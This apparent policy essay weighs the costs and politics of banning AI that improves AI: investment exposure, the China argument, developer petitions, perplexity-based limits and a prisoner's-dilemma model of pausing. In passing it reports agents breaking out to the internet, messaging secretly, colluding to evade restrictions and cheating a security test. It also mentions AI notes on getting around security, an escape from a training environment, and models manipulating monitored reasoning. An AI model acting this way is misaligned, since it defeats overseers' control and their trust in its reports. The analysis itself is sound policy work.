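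Anthropic took in about $17 billion that quarter, more than OpenAI, and nearly broke even. It has also tied its future to self-improvement more openly than OpenAI has. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's share-offering documents that "closing the loop" is its core business plan. On his reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this.

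The start-ups have raised far less, but a ban would leave some of them with nothing to sell. Recursive Superintelligence raised $650 million, slightly more than Alphabet invests in a day. Its co-founder Jeff Clune put the chance of self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five (Schlak, 2026, *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*). Axios reported that the venture-capital firms Khosla Ventures and Radical Ventures led Discovery Loop's funding.

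### How a ban would reach shareholders, lenders and towns

OpenAI rents much of its computing power from companies that have raised money to build it. Its contract with Oracle, for example, requires OpenAI to pay about $60 billion a year from 2027, according to PitchBook (2026). ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026) reports that Oracle said in November it had secured all the financing for its current round of building, including money from its suppliers. If a ban slowed OpenAI's growth so much that it couldn't pay Oracle, Oracle would still have to repay whatever it had borrowed.

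Share prices already react to much smaller news than a ban. On 8 October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was nearer $50 billion than the $70 billion some investors had assumed, mostly because OpenAI and Anthropic count sales through partners differently. That day CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell 8%, Oracle 6% and the chipmaker NVIDIA 3%, according to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The timing doesn't prove that the report caused the falls. But if investors sold because of an accounting difference, they would probably also sell if a law banned the technology they are hoping for.

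Some of the contracts would be hard to leave. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts about $672 billion of signed computing contracts for Anthropic and lists $442 billion of that as non-cancellable. The non-cancellable part includes minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft that Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the chips. Anthropic can leave those deals if the supplier seriously breaches them, but a law banning some of its research would not obviously release it. AIStockWire counts $730 billion for OpenAI, mostly without published cancellation terms. PitchBook's April figure for OpenAI, over $1.15 trillion, is higher partly because it includes deals with chipmakers.

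Under a self-improvement ban, companies could still use the chips to answer customers' questions. When OpenAI restricted Astra in August, its researchers moved most of the freed computing power to other models within a week. Losses would come gradually, as models improved less than investors had expected and customers bought less. A pause on frontier training would do more damage sooner.

Some shareholders might even welcome a ban. In late October, Alphabet lost more than $500 billion in market value in a day after reporting weak advertising revenue and quarterly capital spending of $51.4 billion, which exceeded its $42.3 billion of operating cash, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow* (2026). If a law held back every developer, Alphabet could spend less without falling behind. Its lenders, who recently lent it $100 billion according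 to Rivkin's *Alphabet Inc (GOOG:NASDAQ)*, might also feel safer. Chipmakers and companies that depend on AI alone would not get these benefits.

More voters will soon have a financial stake in AI developers. OpenAI's investors recently valued it at a reported $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*), but most people can't buy its shares. Anthropic was due to list on the Nasdaq exchange in mid-November, which would let pension funds and small savers buy in. Of the 335 pages in its October filing, 93 cover risks, including the risk that its models could develop faster than its safety measures and bring "regulatory intervention" (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Despite that warning, investors could still complain to their senators about a ban.

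The money also reaches particular towns. If 40% of Alphabet's capital budget goes on data centres and networking, that is roughly $80 billion in 2026, much of it spent on buildings. When a site is cancelled, construction workers lose their contracts and the local council loses the taxes it expected. In most industries, this local spending would win a company reliable support in Congress, but data centres have proved unpopular with the people who live near them.

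### Science and medicine

Altman has defended the automated researcher mainly by pointing to its scientific benefits. In October 2025, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, he expected OpenAI's systems to make "small new discoveries" in 2026 and possibly "big ones" by 2028. The first prediction looks too modest, since by August OpenAI was telling officials in Washington that Astra had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, Axios reported.

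Which of these gains a ban would end depends on its terms. Astra solved those problems as a general model, and a model can write proofs without working on its successor. A rule that kept agents away from training code would still let scientists use every existing model. The Sanders-Casar bill would harm science more, because a model good enough to help a mathematician may also have the forbidden capacity to speed up AI research.

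Any ban would still forgo discoveries that only better models could make. If a future model would have found a drug in 2029 and a ban postpones the model by two years, patients get the drug two years later. Supporters of a ban might answer that clinical trials take years however clever the AI is. That is true, but the trials would also start two years later. The delay might be worth accepting to avoid a catastrophe, but it would be a real loss to people who are ill.

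### Would a ban forfeit help with making AI safe?

If Altman and Pachocki are right that people need AI's help to solve alignment in time, a ban on automated AI research would take away the best hope of making AI safe. Anthropic's two successes with automated alignment research, on weak supervision and on failures such as deception, support their view somewhat. A flat ban on AI that improves AI would outlaw both projects, since making a model less deceptive is an improvement.

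A supporter of a ban could reply that alignment has to be solved "in time" because OpenAI and its competitors keep building more capable systems. If the law stopped them, human researchers could take longer over the problem. OpenAI has also admitted that it can't assume alignment will keep pace with capabilities. Automated researchers would speed up both, and if capabilities gained more, people would be worse off despite the extra safety research.

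The reply is convincing only if the ban works everywhere. If developers abroad, or American companies in secret, carried on, the deadline would remain and the law-abiding researchers would have lost their best tools. The argument also applies more to future systems than to present ones, because current agents still need people to choose and define the safety problems.

A legislature could keep much of this research by exempting work on small models, which both of the successful projects used. Inspectors could check a model's size but would struggle to judge whether a project was really about safety. The exemption would have to let researchers use powerful agents to do the work, so it would conflict with a law that banned possessing them. Research on small models would also miss problems that appear only in large ones, and methods that work on small models don't always transfer.

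### The argument from China

According to Roger in *Agentic AI Summit 2026*, a blogger's notes on the event, Sekhon thought competition between the United States and China was one reason for such aggressive spending. The same competition gives opponents of a ban their simplest argument, that American companies would stop and Chinese ones would catch up.

How soon Chinese companies would catch up depends on the size of the gap and how fast they can close it. Suppose a Chinese developer is behind by the amount of progress American companies would make in eight months. If it works at half their speed, it would need sixteen months to reach the point where they stopped. The United States would then lose most of its lead during a one-year pause and all of it under a permanent ban.

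Export controls on chips can lengthen that time. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office says the bill's sponsors want to use them, along with treaties, to stop superintelligence from being built anywhere. In November the government tightened the controls again by requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to that computing power entirely, The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The China argument is therefore much stronger against a permanent American ban than against a temporary pause combined with strict chip controls, and it is weakest against a ban that both countries sign.

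### Washington's position and the industry's money

The Trump administration has avoided formal regulation but has still intervened forcefully. An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Under the order's terms, developers do not need a license. About ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

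None of this restricts research systems that a company keeps for itself. The episode is still relevant to a ban because it showed that a government friendly to the industry could order a company to withdraw its best models, and that the company would comply within days. Anthropic suffered little visible harm, as Dina reports that the company's revenue rose 144% in the quarter that included most of the withdrawal. But the withdrawal involved only two models and lasted nineteen days, so it is very limited evidence of what a ban would do.

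The industry can also spend heavily on elections. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes strict AI rules, had started with more than $100 million. Its backers included the investment firm a16z and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Neither of these early sums is large for the companies involved. Alphabet invests more than $100 million every five hours, so a serious attempt at a ban could draw much more political spending.

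Anthropic's donation shows that the industry isn't united, but it isn't evidence that the company would support a ban on AI research by AI. A company that plans to automate AI research can want safety testing and transparency rules and still want permission to continue.

### Supporters on the left and right

Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety and noted that they included religious leaders. Such a varied group can agree on the statement because it is short. To support the same bill, they would have to agree on much more, including how far to trust a new federal agency.

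Polling published with the Statement found that about two in three American adults thought superintelligence shouldn't be created, at least until it is proven safe and controllable. That majority combines people who would never allow superintelligence with people who would allow it after enough testing. The polling also concerned the finished system, so people in either group could see no problem with an agent that makes a training program faster. Pollsters could better measure support for a ban by describing that job and a ban's possible downsides, then asking whether the job should be legal.

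Sanders and Casar use the incidents of July 2026 to make a more vivid argument. Their announcement describes how more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break their restrictions. One of the messages read "We should obey collective". OpenAI intends to supervise automated researchers, but it was slow to discover this breach, taking nearly two weeks according to the announcement and several days according to Schlak.

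The incidents are good evidence that developers can lose track of their agents, but weaker evidence for banning self-improvement, because the agents were cheating on a security test and nobody had asked them to build a better model. An earlier Reuters report, which Schlak describes, is more relevant because it said OpenAI employees had found notes in which an AI system explained how future versions could get around internal security. The sponsors also went too far in claiming that no company had taken meaningful steps to honour its promises to stop. OpenAI had by then paused some of its training for two weeks, at considerable cost.

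The bill gives this movement a leader in each chamber. Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. But both sponsors are on the left, and their bill has almost no chance of passing in a Republican Congress. Axios notes that Sanders and Bannon have already found common cause against data centres, which suggests a wider alliance might start there.

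On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count. They sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents there and elsewhere complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

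These results don't show support for a research ban, because a voter can oppose a data centre over noise and electricity bills and still use ChatGPT at work. They also come from places where opponents had organised well enough to get a measure on the ballot. But they weaken one of the industry's usual defences, which is that a member of Congress who votes to restrict AI might face opposition from towns that want the investment. In these towns, most voters didn't want it. Supporters of a ban could also get practical help from groups that already know how to win a local campaign, provided those groups care about what the chips are used for.

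### Does waiting make a ban more expensive?

Many supporters want a ban soon because they expect opposition to grow with every year of investment. Recent spending plans seem to support this. OpenAI's planned spending to 2030 rose from about $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July, although the July figure may include more kinds of infrastructure. Alphabet expects to spend significantly more in 2027 than in 2026. Delay would also make a ban harder to pass because every year fewer engineers will be accustomed to writing training code by hand.

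A ban threatens only future payments and profits. OpenAI's contract with Oracle is worth about $300 billion. At $60 billion a year from 2027, OpenAI will have paid $180 billion by the end of 2029, and a ban passed then would endanger the remaining $120 billion. The total at risk across the industry is rising because companies are signing new contracts faster than they pay off old ones, but they can't do that forever.

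The political difficulty of a ban also depends on whether revenue catches up with spending. If it does, as the doubling of Google Cloud's revenue in a year suggests it might, the data centres will pay for themselves by serving customers, and investors will need self-improvement less. If it doesn't, the industry will hit Sekhon's air pocket, share prices will fall even without a ban, and companies will have less money for lobbying, though they might also argue that a ban would ruin them. A ban may therefore be hardest to pass about now, when companies have promised the money but don't yet have the revenue.

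Support could also grow over time. The July incidents helped to produce a bill by September, and Casar was promising a narrower one by November. More people may support a ban as they see AI doing work they thought required a person. But pollsters have not asked the same question about automated research before and after such events, so nobody can tell whether public support is growing faster than opposition. It would also be reckless to wait for a worse incident to win votes, since the purpose of a ban is to prevent one.

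A particular system clearly becomes politically harder to ban once people start using it. Before then, no employee depends on it, no customer has built a product around it, and only investors have anything to lose. Congress could have restricted coding agents in 2024 with fairly little opposition. It could still do the same for automated researchers, at least until companies begin to rely on them.

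### Banning present practice or the 2028 goal

A ban on current practice would cover the agents that already write most of the code at some companies. A narrower ban would allow those agents and forbid only the automated researcher that OpenAI plans for March 2028.

| Who is affected | Ban on present practice | Ban only on the 2028 goal |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers and researchers | Lose tools they use all day | Keep their tools and continue to run the projects |
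| Customers | Models improve more slowly, and some coding tools might disappear | Little change at first |
| Shareholders | Lose current gains as well as hoped-for ones | Lose part of the hoped-for gains |
| Lenders and cloud companies | Face slower growth almost immediately | Have more time to adjust |
| Start-ups such as Discovery Loop | Lose their business | Could sell research tools, but not their main product |
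| Safety researchers | Lose agents that already help them | Lose the automated alignment researcher that OpenAI hopes for |

The narrower ban would be much less disruptive than a ban on present practice for everyone except investors. Faridi reports that Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu credits progress in self-improvement with strengthening the laboratory's position against its competitors. Google would lose that advantage under a ban on present practice but keep it under the narrower one. However, Sekhon said that investors are paying partly for what self-improvement will do later, which the narrower ban would forbid. The vote may therefore not be easy, even though engineers would keep their current tools.

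Investors might lose less from a ban than they fear if supervised agents can deliver most of the gains. The fully automated researchers they are funding also might not arrive on time. Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral thesis at Stanford on self-improving AI and was about to join OpenAI, told Schlak that people still had to choose which part of the code an AI should improve and check whether the result worked. If those limits last beyond 2028, a ban on fully automated research would bring small losses and small benefits in the meantime. Both would be larger if the limits end sooner.

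### Should resilience come first?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan favour measures other than a ban. They call for institutional reform and describe societal resilience as the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They accept that AI is transformative and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they expect AI's effects to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on capabilities. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

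Resilience means making society harder to damage, whoever builds the AI. For example, Sekhon called for stricter licensing and tracking of biological materials at the Berkeley summit, according to 鲍. Google is also adapting its watermarking technology to help DNA manufacturers spot dangerous sequences designed by AI. Hospitals and electricity grids need protection too, because attackers can use AI to find long-standing weaknesses.

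These measures would be far easier to pass than a ban. They don't threaten anyone's investment thesis, they work against Chinese models as well as American ones, and they would be useful even if self-improvement stalled. However, they deal with attacks better than with loss of control. Screening DNA orders could stop a terrorist who had help from a chatbot, but would do much less about an AI system that had escaped supervision and could look for another way to cause harm.

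A legislator who worries mainly about misuse has good reason to put resilience first. That reason is weaker for a legislator who expects AI to start designing its own successors by 2028, because hospitals and power companies replace their systems slowly and might not be ready by then. Such a legislator could support a pause partly to give these institutions time.

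## Do the developers' calls for a slowdown make a ban more likely?

Since June 2026, senior people at Anthropic and OpenAI have said several times that AI development may need to slow down. They have kept working toward automated AI researchers, and in none of their main appeals have they asked a government to ban them.

Most of the appeals concern tools for slowing down, such as shared measurements and ways to check that a rival has stopped. A government could build those tools and never use them. In a slowdown, companies would train or improve their models more slowly, perhaps by choice, whereas a ban would make some of the work illegal whether or not the companies agreed.

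### Anthropic's condition and the employees' petition

Anthropic was the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In its June essay, Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or temporarily stop if its closest competitors verifiably did the same. It thought a meaningful pause would need well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions.

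That is a prediction about Anthropic's own behaviour, and it would no longer apply if even one developer near the frontier refused to slow down. Anthropic acknowledged that one developer could pause alone immediately, but argued that this would mainly change who was in the lead and would not start the wider public deliberation that it thinks is missing.

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several frontier developers published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz reproduced the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.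 The statement had 1,224 signatures within about a day, and Willison later gave the number as 1,324.

The signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Jack Clark and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the statement. Google DeepMind's Jasjeet Sekhon signed it a few days before he told the Berkeley summit that self-improvement was central to the case for investing in AI. A first-day count, which took workforce sizes from LinkedIn, found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These shares are small, but they exclude anyone who signed later, and the workforce figures presumably include sales and office staff.

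*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the petition as a request for help building tools in case a slowdown ever became necessary. The signatories did not ask for a pause, or even for slightly slower progress, so people who disagreed about much else could sign. One OpenAI employee wrote "I'm not in favor of stopping" and promised to fight any permanent pause. Another, Micah Carroll, thought the world might soon want "an internationally coordinated slowdown, or an indefinite ban on AI development". A campaigner who cited the petition as support for a ban would therefore misrepresent the first employee, though not Carroll.

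Dean Ball, who had criticised the Statement on Superintelligence for giving no details of a moratorium, was working at OpenAI by then and signed. His position was fairly consistent. He said he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent.

Nate Soares of MIRI, the nonprofit behind the draft treaty, welcomed the petition as progress but called it "softpedaling". He wanted it to say that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz also preferred that wording but thought the petition would have lost many signatures if it had included the word "stop". That seems likely, and it means nobody knows how many of the 1,224 signatories would have signed a request for an actual limit.

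### Pachocki's essay

In September, on the day OpenAI announced its research intern, Pachocki (2026) went further than the petition. He wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI directs its research toward recursive self-improvement because it considers this "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". He added that this did not make faster AI research the right collective choice. In his view, no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

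Pachocki's main evidence was that OpenAI is gradually losing one of its best ways to monitor its models. OpenAI reads a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that the company tries not to correct in training. He gave three reasons why this is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other agents, which OpenAI does have to train. They are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. They can also solve harder problems without writing anything down.

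Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had shared safety standards. He then wanted governments to turn policies like OpenAI's Preparedness Framework into "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. This appeal comes closest to a ban, because developers would have to stop if they failed to meet the requirements. But they could continue if they met them, and Pachocki wants to build the automated researcher partly to help develop the safety methods needed to do so.

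He defended going ahead on the grounds that people will need powerful AI to defend themselves against other AI, and that advances in alignment have usually come from general progress in AI. Chain-of-thought monitoring, for example, became possible only because OpenAI had built models that reason in words. This is a fair point about the past but a less persuasive reason to continue now, since he also describes in his essay how general progress is weakening that same method.

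Two weeks later, on 21 September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for shared global standards and again listed an automated AI researcher under the first of the company's main goals.

### A limit based on predicting text

By November the debate had turned to what a limit should measure. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported on 23 November that Pachocki had proposed perplexity as the measure, a score for how badly a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-four probability has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model might have a perplexity of 3. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss.

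Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree not to train a model below a certain perplexity until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. OpenAI published its own scores for 13 models to start the discussion. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. A limit that seemed far off in January might therefore have been close by autumn.

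Perplexity measures only the results of pretraining, the long first pass over text, and not the reinforcement learning that follows. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. If developers had agreed in 2023 to improve only slightly on GPT-4's perplexity, they could still have built the reasoning models and coding agents that made an automated research intern possible.

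The same could happen with an automated researcher. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) say it is plausible that today's pretrained models could become superhuman AI researchers through further training alone. These models could then probably build even more capable systems without breaking the limit.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved about 52% as fast as the best models did, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. He wasn't sure that this would hold for the leading companies. If it did, and OpenAI were otherwise on schedule to have an automated researcher by the end of March 2028, a limit that took effect now would stretch the remaining nearly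 16 months of progress to about 31 months, delaying the researcher until around the middle of 2029. That delay would be valuable to anyone working on safety, but it would fall far short of a ban.

Companies could also cheat. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any word containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues still supported the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judged compliance, because it would give developers a first standard to improve.

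### Altman, Brockman, Burnham and Kaplan

On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the idea company policy in a post titled *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control.

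Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that the post did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Downes (2026), in the commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, called the post's proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is fair to the post as written, because developers that set a limit and judge their own safeguards could raise the limit whenever they reached it. It would be too harsh if an outside body set the limits and decided when to loosen them.

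The same day, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), from the UK Prime Minister's Office, reports his warning that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham's request is about as mild as the developers' own, even though he has no AI company to protect.

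Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He thought loss was an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it misses much of what makes models capable, companies could game it, and such a limit would push them toward more reinforcement learning. He also wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Because of the words "without human oversight", this rule, like the Beijing red line, would prohibit a closed loop but permit the supervised researcher that OpenAI plans.

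| Appeal | What it asks for | Effect on an automated AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | A slowdown or pause, if rivals verifiably join | Probably delays it while the pause lasts |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July | Tools | None until somebody uses them |
| Pachocki, September | Voluntary slowdowns, then compulsory safety standards | Stops it if the developer fails the standard |
| Altman and Brockman, November | Limits on superintelligence that loosen over time | None, unless the first limit is very low |
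| Burnham, November | International principles | Could rule out an unsupervised one |
| Kaplan, December | No self-improvement without human oversight | Rules out only an unsupervised one |

### Why each company waits for the others

The developers all give roughly the same reason for not slowing down much on their own, which is that a rival would overtake them. Axios compared their position to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Suppose there are only two companies, A and B, and each must race or pause. The numbers show how good each outcome is for each company, with A's first.

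| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So they both race and get 1, although they would each get 3 if both paused.

Suppose inspectors catch two out of three companies that race in secret, and a company that gets caught ends up with 1 instead of 4. Racing alone is then worth 2 on average (a one-third chance of 4 and a two-thirds chance of 1). If B pauses, A does better by pausing too, because 3 is more than 2, so an agreement to pause becomes stable. But if B races, A still gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing, so racing together is also stable.

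Which of these happens depends on how much each company trusts the other to pause. If A thinks B will pause with probability *q*, pausing is worth 3*q* to A and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Pausing is better only if *q* is more than one half. The tools the petitioners want would therefore make a pause possible but would not ensure it, because each company would still need to believe that the other was more likely than not to pause.

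A ban with penalties would change the result more. Suppose a law subtracts 2 from the payoff of any company that races, whatever the other does. A lone racer would get 2, and two racers would get −1 each. Pausing would then be better for A whether B paused (3 against 2) or raced (0 against −1), and the same would be true for B, so neither would need to trust the other. If developers really do face this dilemma, their own explanation is a good argument for a law, at least for companies that the same law covers.

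The model leaves out a great deal. There are more than two companies, some of them in China, and one that is far ahead has different reasons to pause from one that is catching up. Companies can also slow down partially. They deal with one another repeatedly, so a company that cheats this year may find nobody willing to pause with it next year. Staff and investors can object. The numbers also cover only the effects on the companies, though most of the harm from a disaster caused by losing control of AI would fall on everyone else. A company that paused alone would suffer in that disaster too.

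The temptation to cheat may also grow during a pause. Larsen and colleagues warn that researchers would keep finding better training methods that the limit barred them from using. A company that broke the agreement after a year could apply all of them at once, so the payoff for racing alone might by then have risen from 4 to 6.

The 0 for pausing alone looks too pessimistic for short pauses. OpenAI partially paused training in July, and in September, when an agent escaped from a training environment, it stopped training and testing its most capable models. Altman and Brockman say the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra by November. A pause of weeks evidently doesn't ruin a leading developer, though nobody has tried one lasting a year.

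### Hype, self-interest and Howard's challenge

Some critics think the warnings are a form of advertising. The best test is whether a company gives anything up. OpenAI lost time through its two pauses, and its perplexity scores gave competitors a clearer view of its position. Neither is a good way to seek publicity. A company gives up much less by signing a petition for future tools, so the charge of hype is harder to dismiss there.

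Other critics suspect that the developers want rules that suit them. They have some grounds for this. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, and Willison noted that Anthropic has also called for "a crack down on industrial-scale distillation operations". Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers, and one effect of stopping it would be to protect Anthropic from cheaper competitors.

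A capability limit that applied to every developer is harder to explain as an attempt to keep out start-ups. It would hold back the leader first and give everyone else time to catch up. Expensive audits and licences would be more useful to a large company that wanted to exclude start-ups. Developers also have an innocent reason to involve the government, because competitors who privately agree to hold back their products may break competition law. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the petition, mentioned antitrust problems.

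Jeremy Howard challenged the leading laboratory to keep its top-ranked model out of its own frontier research. This challenge is more awkward for the developers, because a laboratory could do this without a treaty or anyone's permission. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have accepted it, although OpenAI's restrictions on Astra in August partly met it.

Anthropic would presumably answer, as it does about pausing alone, that somebody else would take the lead. Howard would hardly mind, because he wants to open self-improvement to more people, not slow it down. His rule would be a poor safety policy for someone who fears self-improvement itself, since it would leave more groups racing and give inspectors more places to look. But he doesn't have to share the companies' fears to point out that they haven't acted on them. A leading developer could go part of the way toward his rule by promising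 to wait several months before using each new model in its own research, which would show some sincerity and set it back only a limited amount.

Jacob Coxon criticized the developers in another way, by resigning from Anthropic. He accused both of his former employers of racing toward self-improving AI, which is close to what Pachocki wrote about OpenAI's research, though Pachocki stayed and asked for rules. Giving up a job at a leading developer is good evidence that Coxon meant what he said, but it isn't evidence of whether Anthropic would keep its word if its rivals stopped.

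### Admissions and substitutes

The developers' statements give supporters of a ban some useful quotations. A lobbyist who tells Congress that fears of self-improvement are science fiction will have to explain why Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed a warning about it. In September, Sanders and Casar accused the companies of failing to keep their promises to stop. The claim that no company can stop alone also weakens the usual case for leaving safety to the companies.

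So far, though, governments have responded with measures milder than a ban, and often milder than the developers asked for. On 29 September Donald Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Within days, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). The petitioners had wanted an international effort, which is hard to imagine working without China.

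The accord probably didn't displace a ban in Washington, because this administration would not have supported one. Britain is a better example of displacement. A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September, and Burnham has since indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The bill might not have banned anything, but it would have been binding, and it must now wait until many countries agree.

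Even legislators who are willing to regulate now use the developers' vocabulary. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published on 4 September, the legislators who led the writing of three state AI safety laws called on frontier laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework immediately. They may have turned to the laboratories because state laws can't bind a company in another country. But the developers had asked the government to act in July, so each side can now wait for the other.

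The appeals therefore make a flat ban on AI that improves AI less likely in the near term, but a narrow ban on unsupervised self-improvement more likely. A cautious legislator can support pacing instead of a flat ban, and so sound serious about the danger while leaving every coding agent in place. Casar's promised "skinny bill" still needs a definition, and if he used Kaplan's phrase, "recursive self-improvement without human oversight", Anthropic would find it difficult to object. OpenAI could probably accept that bill too, since it could still build its automated researcher by March 2028.
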